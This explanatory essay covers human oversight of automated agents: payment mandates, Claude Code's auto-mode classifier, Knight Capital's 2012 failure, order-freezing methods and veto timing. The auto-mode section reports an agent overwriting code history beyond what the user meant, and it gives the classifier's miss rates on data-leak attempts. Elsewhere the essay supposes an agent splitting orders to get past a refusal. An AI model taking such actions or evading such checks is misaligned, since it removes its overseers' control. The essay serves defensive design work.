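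The specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. A sample mandate in the documentation, for a pair of limited-edition trainers, lasts one hour.

The rule against using a mandate twice is weaker. After an agent presents a purchase under an open mandate, it must not present another until it receives a receipt showing that the first failed. Payment firms may reject a second purchase, but the protocol does not require them to. This is odd, because AP2's designers assume that any agent could be an attacker. They do suggest having ordinary code control the agent's signing key and check each purchase before signing. A company relying on the one-use limit would still be wise to choose a payment firm that counts uses itself.

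A merchant that can't tell whether a purchase meets the constraints can send it back for the user to approve the final cart.

### How auto mode checks a coding agent

Claude Code's auto mode, the automated check that stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester study, limits the agent's actions and decides most cases without the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the software checks, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* documents the current rules.

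| Action | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | It goes ahead without a check |
| Editing most files inside the project | It goes ahead, because the user can review and undo the edit later |
| Anything covered by a narrow rule the user wrote to allow it | It goes ahead |
| Other shell commands, web requests, outside tools, files outside the project | A second AI model, the *classifier*, allows or blocks it |
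| Anything the user wrote a rule to be asked about | The user decides |
| Anything the user wrote a rule to forbid | Claude Code blocks it, in auto mode and every other mode |

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that errs towards blocking. If that judgment is to block, it reasons through the case before deciding. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.

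More than 20 default rules describe what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or switching off security logs. The user's instructions can override some of them, but Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to take such an action must leave auto mode or run the command personally. If a check returns no verdict, for example because it times out, Claude Code blocks the action.

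After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops instead if it is running unattended.

The agent also can't easily widen its own limits. The classifier trusts the code repositories that the project was connected to at the start of the session. If the agent connects a new one during the session, the classifier treats it as external until the user says otherwise.

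### Fixed rules and interpreted limits

A fixed rule such as "at most £10.20 a unit" gives the same answer every time, and the reviewer can work out in advance what it allows. But it covers only what its author foresaw, and it may test the wrong thing. A rule that allows any command beginning with "python" also allows a Python program that deletes the user's files. Auto mode's classifier is supposed to judge what a command would do instead. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script.

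The outcome is less certain when a limit has to be interpreted. When Anthropic launched auto mode, the classifier that decides which actions to block stopped 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for similar actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, and after tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks differ from the 52 real actions, so the drop doesn't show how much the classifier has improved at catching agents that go further than the user wanted.

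In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent overwrote the stored history of the code. The classifier had treated the request as permission to do so. Deciding what an approval covers is hard even for people, and a fixed rule against overwriting history would have made that judgement unnecessary.

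It therefore seems best to use fixed rules for the worst outcomes and a model for the rest. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies that work roughly this way. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers forbid commands that delete whole folders. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, goes back to checking each action by hand when working on live systems. Anthropic published the interviews to promote auto mode, so they are not evidence of how well it works.

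The purchasing company could do the same. Ordinary code would enforce the price, the quantity and the list of suppliers, and a model could look for problems that no rule covers, such as a new handling fee in B's terms.

### Rules that allow almost anything

Fixed rules are useful only if they block some actions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command in a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly as much.

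Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, 48% of users had a rule that excluded almost nothing, and in the second, about 24% did. Even the lower figure is high for people who had taken the trouble to write a limit. According to Anthropic, many wrote broad rules for convenience, because a broad rule stops the interruptions.

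Auto mode suspends these broad rules so that the commands they would have allowed go to the classifier. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

A purchasing limit of £1,000 a unit would be just as ineffective. The reviewer can test a limit by checking which of last month's proposals it would have stopped. If it would have stopped none, the agent may have proposed only good orders, or the limit may be too loose. Submitting a few deliberately bad test orders would help the reviewer tell which.

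### Knight Capital's missing count

A sensible limit is useless unless the software enforces it. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, accidentally sent millions of orders and lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated and settled with Knight, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong.

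Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. A function called Power Peg had once done part of this work. It counted the shares as they traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted shares to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

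In July 2012 Knight installed new software on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new software reused a setting that had formerly switched on Power Peg. On 1 August, 212 customer orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without the counter, Power Peg kept sending orders long after the customers' orders had been filled.

In about 45 minutes Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. The loss averaged more than $10 million a minute, so at that rate a three-minute review during the incident would have cost over $30 million.

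Knight did have limits, including one that kept the price of each order within 9.5% of the market price at the time the customer's order arrived. It didn't apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Even if it had, it would not have limited the number of orders at an acceptable price.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares began to accumulate, but no software stopped new orders when the account exceeded it. Knight's total unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount. The firm relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits, gave no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from.

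Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, but this made things worse because Power Peg then started on those servers as well. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent 97 automatic emails that mentioned Power Peg. Staff missed this warning because they did not usually read emails of that kind.

### What brokers must check before an order leaves

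Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the *market access rule*. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. They must have controls reasonably designed to stop three kinds of order before it reaches the market:

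- an order that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- an order with a mistaken price or size, whether on its own or together with others over a short period;
- an order that appears to be a duplicate.

The firm must also have controls to ensure that its orders comply with other regulations. It must review all these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they meet the rule.

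The SEC found that Knight's screen could not satisfy the rule because it showed positions only after the trades had happened. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. That comparison would have shown that 212 orders had turned into millions. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

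The rule lets each firm choose its own limits, so a firm could still set one too high to prevent a serious loss. But the rule rightly requires software to block an order that exceeds a limit. The purchasing company should do the same, because a person who sees the order on a screen afterwards can only try to cancel it.

### Permitted orders that add up

Suppose the company lets the agent place any order under £5,000. Forty such orders could cost almost £200,000. An agent that placed one after every new ranking would place all forty in 13 minutes and 20 seconds, which could fall entirely between two reviews held 15 minutes apart. The agent might also split a £12,000 order into three orders of £4,000, perhaps because that was the easiest way to finish its task after a refusal.

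The reviewer therefore needs to limit the total, for example to £20,000 a day, as well as each order. AP2 has a *budget* constraint for repeated purchases, which adds each payment to a running total and refuses any that would take the total over the maximum. The market access rule similarly requires limits on each customer's combined orders and on the firm's.

How well a limit works depends partly on when the software counts an order. Knight's position limits for its trading groups did not count orders that it had sent but had not yet traded. If the purchasing software counted only paid invoices, the agent could spend the daily budget many times over before the first invoice arrived. The software should set aside the money for an order when it sends the order, and release the money if the supplier refuses.

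Two agents that share a budget could also both see £5,000 left and spend £10,000 between them, so the software has to check the balance and set the money aside in one atomic operation.

Individually permitted orders can add up to problems other than overspending. Forty of them could all go to B and leave the factory dependent on one supplier, or fill the warehouse with parts it doesn't need. Auto mode has a similar gap. It returns to manual approval after 20 blocked actions, but not after any number of permitted ones. The classifier does have access to earlier permitted actions, however, and may detect a pattern. Nobody can list every total that might matter, so a person should still periodically review everything an agent has done.

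### Limits that go out of date

A reviewer's limit can stay in force after the conditions it was meant for have changed. The £10.20 cap makes sense while most suppliers charge about £10. If the market price falls to £8, the cap allows an order at 27.5% above that. If the market price rises to £11, the agent can't buy anything. Investors run the same risk with limit orders. If bad news about a company arrives while an investor's order to buy its shares at £10.20 is still open, faster traders will sell to that investor at a price nobody else would now pay.

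How quickly limits go out of date depends on the facts behind them, which tend to change more slowly than the ranking. Suppose that about once every eight working hours, something happens that would lead the reviewer to set different limits. Under the random model of changes, the limits have a 6% chance of going out of date within 30 minutes and an over 99% chance within a 40-hour working week. A 30-minute approval is therefore fairly safe in this respect, while a standing approval would need regular review. AP2's designers expect some open mandates to last a long time, and recommend that agents notify users about these mandates and let users manage them.

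The reviewer could instead tie the price limit to the market, for example at 2% above the median price from vetted suppliers. The limit would then be £10.20 when the median was £10 and £8.16 when it was £8. But it would also rise to £15.30 if the median reached £15, when the reviewer might prefer to wait before buying. It's safer to set a fixed maximum too and apply whichever is lower.

A cap tied to the market also depends on current data. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Any limit calculated from the test data would also have been wrong. Knight added a check of the test data to a checklist, but the SEC found that the firm had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

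The list of vetted suppliers can also change after the reviewer approves the limits. If B fails an inspection, the agent should stop buying from B immediately. If a colleague adds a sixth supplier, the reviewer's approval may not cover it. The cautious rule is to buy only from suppliers that were on the list when the reviewer approved the limits and are still on it when the agent orders.

### Approving updates to the system itself

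Limits can also apply to changes in the software that makes the recommendations. AI software used as a medical device can improve with new data, but a change to an approved device may need a new application. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

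In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks that a plan for changing AI software describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The plan must include the results that a new version has to achieve. For example, a manufacturer of software that detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and release the new version only if it still finds at least 92% of the strokes in a test set. By approving this plan, the FDA would approve the kind of change and the test without seeing the new version.

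The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. A high-risk system must go through a new *conformity assessment*, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after its release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The EU's version may be a weaker safeguard than the FDA's, because for many high-risk uses the provider carries out the assessment itself, and no outsider has to agree to the planned changes in advance.

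The purchasing company could approve updates to its ranking model in the same way. It might save 200 past rankings along with the choices its experts would have made, and allow any new version that matches those choices in at least 95% of cases. An update that changed the data sources or the purpose of the ranking would fall outside the plan and need new approval.

Small permitted changes can add up, just as small orders can. If each new version is allowed to agree with the experts one percentage point less often than the one before, ten updates could lower agreement from 95% to 85% without breaking the rule. Every version should therefore have to meet the standard set for the version that people originally approved. The test cases also need replacing, because a model can keep doing well on last year's rankings after the market has changed.

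## Slowing the changes in recommendations

Within approved limits, the agent can change its choice any number of times. If a person has to review each order, the company can instead make the agent change its recommendation less often, so that it still recommends the same supplier when the review ends. There are four common ways to do this.

| Method | Rule for the purchasing agent | Time for review | What the company gives up |
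|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum duration | Keep each top supplier for at least five minutes | Enough, if the reviewer starts early | Better offers during the five minutes |
| Minimum gain | Replace the top supplier only if another is at least 3% cheaper | Usually longer, but with no guarantee | Savings below 3% |
| Frozen period | Leave deliveries due in the next two weeks unchanged | Days, for deliveries outside the frozen period | Late changes to what the factory receives |
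| Set decision times | Order only every five minutes | Enough, if the agent announces each order beforehand | Orders between those times |

None of these rules stops the market from moving, so the software must still check the facts just before the order goes out.

### Minimum durations

Suppose a review takes three minutes and the agent has to keep each new top recommendation for at least five. If B takes first place at 11:55, it stays there until at least noon. A reviewer who starts at 11:57 finishes at noon, but one who starts at 11:58 finishes at 12:01, when the agent may be recommending D. The reviewer therefore has to start within two minutes of the change, or within one if the order takes another minute to reach the supplier.

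A reviewer with other work might look at the screen at any point in the five minutes, and would then start in time in only 40% of cases. A longer minimum helps, but also makes it more likely that another supplier has overtaken B by the end. The table assumes, as before, that changes come at random and that each switches the recommendation to one of the other four suppliers.

| Minimum duration | Reviews that finish in time, random start | Another supplier would be on top by the end, quiet market | The same, busy market |
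|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0% | 42% | 78% |
| 5 minutes | 40% | 57% | 80% |
| 10 minutes | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 78% | 80% |

Alerting the reviewer when a new recommendation appears would be cheaper. If the reviewer starts within 30 seconds, a minimum of four and a half minutes between changes leaves enough time to review the recommendation and send the order.

In the busy market, the last column hardly rises after three minutes, because by then B is little more likely than any other supplier to be on top. A 15-minute minimum can still be worse than a three-minute one, because prices can drift further apart the longer the agent waits.

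### Minimum gains

With a minimum gain of 3%, the recommendation switches from supplier B, which charges £10, to supplier D only if D charges £9.70 or less. B would then have to beat D's price by 3% to return, so two suppliers with nearly equal prices can't trade places every 20 seconds.

Suppose B and D both charge £10, the agent recommends B, and the gap between their prices moves randomly up or down by 5p at each re-ranking. Over the nine re-rankings in a review, the probability that D undercuts B at some point is 75%. The probability that it does so by at least 15p is 34%, and by at least 30p, under 4%. Requiring a minimum gain of 30p therefore makes a change during the review unlikely, but the company may forgo a saving of just under £300 on 1,000 units. It also doesn't guarantee that the recommendation will stay the same for the three minutes of the review, because a sudden cut in D's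 price to £9.50 would change it at once.

The natural minimum is the cost of making a change. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a seller of perishable goods who orders early and revises the order as forecasts change. Late additions cost more per unit, and cancellations carry a penalty, so a slightly better forecast may not be worth acting on. The purchasing agent has no such costs until it orders. At £40 an hour, another three-minute review costs £2, which is far too little to justify a £300 threshold. The threshold might still be justified because frequent changes stop any review from finishing.

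Economic theory gives some support for keeping a recommendation while it remains acceptable. *Minimizing Volatility* (2026) considers a firm that wants to minimise the cost of adjusting its output. If what the firm can produce next depends entirely on what it produces now, it should keep output the same for as long as that is feasible. Adjusting to every change, for instance to stay in the middle of the feasible range, is strictly worse. This argument applies only where avoiding changes is the main aim, so it doesn't cover cases where switching to another recommendation would save substantial money.

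### Schedule nervousness in factories

Manufacturers faced the problem of unstable recommendations decades ago. Material requirements planning software works backwards from the products a factory plans to finish to calculate which parts it needs and when. If a bicycle maker moves 100 bicycles forward by a week, the software also moves the orders for wheels and spokes. Planners call repeated revisions of this kind *nervousness*, and they usually reduce it by freezing the near-term part of the schedule.

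*A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems* tested five remedies in simulations. Freezing the schedule and charging a cost for each change did best under most conditions. Extra stock was not cost-effective. The simulations covered only nervousness that arises as the planning period rolls forward. They left out uncertain demand and supply, which are closer to the purchasing agent's problem.

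In simulations for *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons*, freezing up to half of the planning period had only a marginal effect on production and inventory costs. Freezing a number of orders worked better than freezing a number of weeks. Meistering and Stadtler (2015), in *Rolling Schedules with Capacitated Lot-Sizing and Service Level Constraints*, note that freezing everything gives total stability but needs large inventories and often misses the intended level of service.

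The length of the frozen period depends on how long people and suppliers need to prepare. Porsche's Leipzig plant sets the order of cars about two weeks before assembly and typically adjusts it four hours before production, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Why smart sequencing is becoming a backbone of modern vehicle assembly*. It aims to build 95 of every 100 cars in the planned order. The work on a simple car and a complex one can differ by about 50%, so a bad sequence overloads the workers. A stable sequence also helps the logistics staff. Software calculates the whole sequence, and an employee checks it and usually adopts it unchanged. The freeze gives that employee time to check, though the high acceptance rate doesn't measure how closely anyone looks.

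In *Stochastic Multi-Objective Sales and Operations Planning with Plan Stability Objectives*, Abay, Kaihara and Kokuryo (2026) simulated much longer freezes, of one to seven months, for an Ethiopian vehicle maker whose parts come mainly from China and can take six to ten months to arrive. Longer freezes did not change profit significantly, but they made customers wait longer for delivery. Lost sales rose by about a third when the freeze went from one month to two, and were highest at seven months. Abay and colleagues chose three months as a compromise.

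They also report that "instability" fell by 29.6%, but that figure measures how smooth each plan is, by comparing planned output in neighbouring months. A reviewer would care about revisions from one plan to the next, and these changed little. Revisions for the month about to start fell by 2.6% once the freeze exceeded two months, while revisions for the whole plan rose by 1% as the freeze lengthened from one month to three. The total planning period also grew with the frozen part, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of freezing.

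### When an aircraft's arrival time stops changing

Air traffic controllers face a faster version of the same problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses software to schedule when each aircraft crosses a set point on its way to the airport. The software bases these times on wind forecasts, flight plans and required spacing, according to the FAA's *Section 25. Time‐Based Flow Management (TBFM)*. At first, the scheduled time can move with each radar update, but automatic rescheduling stops when the aircraft's estimated arrival passes a preset *freeze horizon*, according to the FAA definition in Angle of Attack's *Unfrozen*.

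An air traffic controller needs a fixed target time for a reason similar to the purchasing reviewer's. A controller who has to delay an aircraft by two minutes must choose how, for example by slowing it down or lengthening its route, and can't plan this if the target keeps changing. According to the definition in Angle of Attack's *Freeze Horizon*, the time is held constant to allow this planning. The horizon can be a distance from the crossing point or a flying time to it, and it varies with the class of traffic.

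In Europe, controllers have begun to sequence arrivals when aircraft are farther from the airport. *Extended AMAN* describes slowing aircraft when they are usually 180 to 200 nautical miles away, or about 24 to 27 minutes at 450 knots. The arrival time may freeze at a different point. Slowing aircraft earlier lets them absorb delay gradually instead of circling near the airport. *Extended Arrival Management (AMAN) horizon*, from the European air traffic research partnership SESAR JU, reports that in exercises at Reims, aircraft spent up to a minute less in holding stacks and controllers' workload stayed manageable.

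Frozen times can still change through a recalculation known as "rippling", which happens when staff order it or somebody changes the software's settings, according to the FAA's *Notice 7210.890 TBFM*. A purchasing company that freezes its agent's recommendations for five minutes would likewise need a rule for engineers who install a new model during that time.

### Frequent batch auctions

The best-known advocates of making decisions at set times are in finance. Most stock exchanges trade continuously and process orders one at a time as they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed replacing this with *frequent batch auctions*, held for example every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrive in each interval, treat them as simultaneous and execute all the trades at a single price where supply meets demand.

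Budish and colleagues drew their evidence from two investments that track the same US share index, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. The two prices move together almost perfectly over a minute but hardly at all over a millisecond, so a trader who sees one price move first can trade the other at an outdated price. Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the typical profit on each stayed about the same. The researchers concluded that competition had made traders faster without reducing the total profit available, which they estimated at about $75 million a year for this pair alone. One firm had spent roughly $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities to save about three milliseconds.

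In continuous trading, a trader who is a tenth of a millisecond faster than everyone else wins every race to trade on news. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, that lead matters only if the news breaks in the last tenth of a millisecond before an auction, which is 0.1% of the time. Otherwise, several traders see the news before the auction and have to compete on price.

One objection is that investors have to wait for the auction to be sure of their price, although a tenth of a second matters little to most of them. A more serious objection is that an exchange acting alone might lose business to rivals that still trade continuously. Exchanges also have little reason to end the race, because they earn money by selling faster connections and data. Trading data show that the race exists, but the case that auctions would improve the market rests mainly on a theoretical model. Taiwan's stock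 exchange, which had long matched orders in periodic auctions, switched to continuous trading in 2020.

Budish and colleagues designed the auctions to curb competition on speed, not to let people review trades. Nobody can review a trade in a tenth of a second, and even a five-minute interval would not by itself leave time for review, because the exchange calculates the result at the end of the interval and executes the trades at once. To leave time for review, the purchasing agent would have to announce at noon the order it intends to place at 12:05. PJM's software does something similar when it solves a case for a target time several minutes ahead.

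### BRACE

BRACE, a controller for robots and other agents that plan with language models, combines two minimum durations. Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, built it because each new plan takes time to compute, and an agent that replans constantly can miss its deadlines. When something triggers a new plan, BRACE permits it only if

- at least δ steps have passed since the last call to the planner (the *cooldown*), and
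- at least ω steps have passed since the plan last changed (the *commit window*).

Otherwise the agent keeps its current plan. Repeated failures can override both rules. BRACE also works with a second tool that shortens the text the planner reads.

The share of planning calls that missed their deadline fell from 85.5% to 4.7% in a simulated navigation task and from 100% to 4.7% in a simulated traffic task with eight agents. The navigation gain came from shortening the text, which cut the misses to 3.6% even without BRACE. BRACE without shortening left them at 85.3%. In a task where robots handed over a shoe, shortening alone left every call late, but BRACE alone halved the misses and more than halved the time robots spent waiting for one another.

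Liu and colleagues also varied δ and ω in a simplified environment, which is the most direct test of the waiting rules. These are the results with the quickest detection of deadlocks, in which agents get stuck:

| Cooldown (steps) | Commit window (steps) | Success | Plan changes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.3% | 13.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 81.7% | 21.7 |
| 0 | 2 | 75.0% | 23.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 78.3% | 20.7 |

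Success was highest with no enforced wait. Runs with waits also had more plan changes, although Liu and colleagues say longer windows reduce them. Deadlocks rose from none to between 11 and 15 per run with waits, so perhaps agents that could not replan immediately stayed stuck longer and then needed more plans to get free.

On a real robot arm, BRACE with shortened text succeeded in 10 of 25 attempts at picking fruit, up from 6, and in 8 of 25 at a pushing task, up from 3. It also made fewer new plans per attempt. The samples are small, so chance could explain the differences, and the test didn't separate the effect of the waits from that of the shortening. No person reviewed the plans, and the waits in the table lasted two or three steps, so BRACE offers little evidence on whether a slower system is easier to oversee.

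### Stability, commitments and computing cost

BRACE's main aim was to meet deadlines. A reviewer wants a new plan to be easy to check, and other people want it to keep promises already made to them. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, tested whether a planner that pursues one of these goals also achieves the others. They simulated a warehouse where packages fell off vehicles and vehicles broke down, and replanned 48 problems in three ways.

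| Goal of the new plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Find any workable plan quickly | Faster by orders of magnitude |
| Keep as many of the old actions as possible | Most similar to the old plan, but generally broke the most commitments |
| Keep commitments to other agents | Broke the fewest commitments |

The most similar plans broke the most commitments, and an example shows how this can happen. Suppose supplier A is due to deliver on Monday and supplier B on Tuesday, and the factory has booked a crew to unload on Tuesday. If B's lorry breaks down, the most similar plan might keep both suppliers and move B to Wednesday, which leaves the crew with nothing to do. Replacing both suppliers changes more of the plan but could keep the Tuesday delivery.

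Talamadupula and colleagues favor similar plans partly because changes must be explained to human supervisors. They count the actions that appear in only one of the two plans, since each needs explaining. This count is a reasonable guide to a reviewer's workload, but it gives a change to tomorrow's delivery the same weight as a change to next month's.

Geiger (2010), in *On the comparison of plans*, proposes a measure that gives near-term changes more weight. It multiplies the size of each change in starting time by a factor that shrinks with distance from the present:

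**instability = sum of (I^distance × change in starting time)**

The planner chooses I, for example by judging that a change matters 20% less for each working week further away. If distances are measured in working days, I is the fifth root of 0.8, about 0.956. Delaying tomorrow's delivery by two days scores 1.9, while the same delay to a delivery 20 working days away scores 0.8. Geiger did not test the measure in a factory, but the weights suit a reviewer, who still has time to review next month's change.

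### When a hold is worth its cost

A hold pays for itself if the errors that the review catches are worth more than the better offers the company misses. For one order, that means

**p × c × L > q × g**

where p is the chance that the recommended order has a serious fault, c is the share of such faults the reviewer catches, L is the loss from one fault, q is the chance that another supplier is on top when the order goes out, and g is the average saving that supplier would have offered.

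Suppose 2% of recommended orders have a fault that costs £5,000, and the reviewer catches 80% of them. The review is then worth £80 an order. With the review, four minutes pass between observation and execution, and by then another supplier ranks first 51% of the time in the quiet market and 79% in the busy one. If that supplier would save £100 on average, the hold costs £51 an order in the quiet market and £79 in the busy one. The hold is therefore clearly worth having in the quiet market but barely breaks even in the busy one.

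The result depends heavily on what share of faults the reviewer catches. If that share were only 13.6%, the rate at which testers refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, the review would be worth less than £14 an order and the hold would lose money in both markets.

The company can limit the savings it misses during a hold by ending the hold early whenever another supplier is more than 3% cheaper. Each time it does this, however, it interrupts a review.

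### When freezing is dangerous

The worst result of a hold so far has been a missed saving, but a hold can do much more harm if the frozen choice becomes unsafe or impossible. In a harder version of the shoe task, Liu and colleagues found that robots with a frozen plan never succeeded, while those with BRACE and shortened text succeeded 80% of the time and made about 37 planning calls per run. In the traffic simulation, near-misses rose from 24.7 to 29.2 per run with BRACE, although there were no collisions. The experiment doesn't establish that the waits caused the rise, but a vehicle that has to keep its plan for a few more steps can get closer to another vehicle.

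A hold should therefore delay replacements but never withdrawals. If B's certificate lapses at 11:57, the agent should stop recommending B immediately, even if it has to wait until noon to propose D. Having no recommendation in the meantime is acceptable for an optional purchase. But a power grid that loses a generator, or a vehicle heading for an obstacle, needs a new instruction immediately, so these systems need a tested emergency response that can replace the frozen plan during the hold.

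*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends a similar balance for scheduling AI agents. The scheduler keeps work already under way fixed by default and penalizes each avoidable change, but recalculates when an event invalidates the plan. One model is the Zwicky Transient Facility, a telescope that computes a new schedule when conditions such as cloud make the old one useless. Jarmak calls this evidence "directional" because none of it comes from fleets of software agents.

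The exceptions have to be few. If every price change counts as an emergency, the reviewer will again get a new recommendation every 20 seconds. Suppliers may also exploit a hold they know about. B could take first place with a low price and raise it a minute later, knowing that the agent can't switch to D until noon. The check before the order would stop the company from paying the higher price, but the review would have been wasted and D's offer might be gone. Ending the hold as soon as B worsens its terms would remove the incentive.

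## Supervising with the power to veto or stop

Holding each order gives a person time to approve it, but the company misses some better offers while it waits. The company could instead let the agent order at full speed while a reviewer watches and stops any order that looks wrong, which is called putting the reviewer "on the loop".

### The time condition

To stop an action, the reviewer has to notice a problem, decide what to do and carry out the stop, all before the action becomes irreversible:

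**time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the action is irreversible**

The reviewer's time to stop an action starts when the system begins the action or announces it. Suppose Supplier B lets customers cancel an order free of charge for ten minutes. The reviewer sees the order after one minute, spends three minutes checking it and needs ten seconds to cancel. That takes four minutes and ten seconds, so the reviewer can stop a bad order with almost six minutes to spare.

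Now suppose the agent pays a new supplier by instant bank transfer. The money arrives in ten seconds and the bank won't recall it. The reviewer still needs over four minutes, so they can't use their power to stop the payment.

A reviewer can meet the condition on average and still notice some orders too late. If the reviewer does other work and takes four minutes on average to notice an order, the average total is seven minutes and ten seconds, well within B's ten minutes. But if the time to notice follows an exponential distribution, the reviewer will notice 18% of orders too late.

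An agent that places an order every 20 seconds places 30 in ten minutes, but a reviewer can check about three in that time. A veto then protects the company only if the reviewer can tell at a glance which orders need checking.

### Delay, stages and reversal

The company can give the reviewer more time with a *veto period*, a delay during which the reviewer can object. If the bank holds each payment for 15 minutes, the reviewer has ample time. But the facts behind the payment can go out of date during the delay. In the quiet market, the top supplier has only a 5% chance of staying on top for 15 minutes, so the software should recheck the facts before it releases the money.

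Another method is to carry out the action in stages. The agent could buy 1,000 units as ten orders of 100, placed five minutes apart. If the reviewer takes 12 minutes to notice a mistake and stop the agent, three orders will have gone out, and the company will have spent £3,000 instead of £10,000. Staging helps only with faults that show up early. If the components crack after a month's use, all ten orders will have gone out before anyone knows.

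Making a decision reversible extends the deadline for reviewing it. A right to return the goods within 14 days gives the reviewer two weeks instead of ten minutes. However, a refund doesn't restore the production the factory lost while waiting for the right parts, and other people may have acted on the order in the meantime.

It would be sensible to sort the agent's actions by how long they stay reversible and how hard they are to undo. The reviewer can supervise the ones that are reversible and easy to undo. A harmful action that becomes irreversible within seconds needs prior approval or a software-enforced limit.

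### When stopping does harm

Stopping an agent partway can leave things worse than letting it finish or never starting it. If the agent has cancelled the contract with Supplier A and is about to sign with B, a reviewer who stops it leaves the factory with no supplier. At Knight Capital, staff who removed the new software during the emergency increased the losses.

The company therefore has to decide in advance what happens after a stop. The agent might finish the linked steps or undo them, and the time this takes counts towards the time condition.

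The reviewer may also stop a good action by mistake. If p is the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss from letting a harmful one through, and S the loss from stopping a good one, the reviewer should stop it when

**p × L > (1 − p) × S**

If a bad order costs £5,000 and stopping a good one costs £500, the reviewer should stop any order with more than about a 9% chance of being bad. The decision is much harder when people could die from either mistake.

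### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

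The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming directly at them. They sent an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The minute they had was long enough to hold fire, but they had little reason to. They had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the Tornado had been a missile.

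The crew could do little about the causes of the mistake:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's encrypted identification system had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the airmen didn't know about it.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification system that all coalition aircraft used.
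- Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace.

The time condition was of limited use here because a crew can't notice an error, even with more time, if the screen shows no sign of it.

US Central Command's own investigation did not blame the crew. It found that they had fired in perceived self-defence, within the rules, and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

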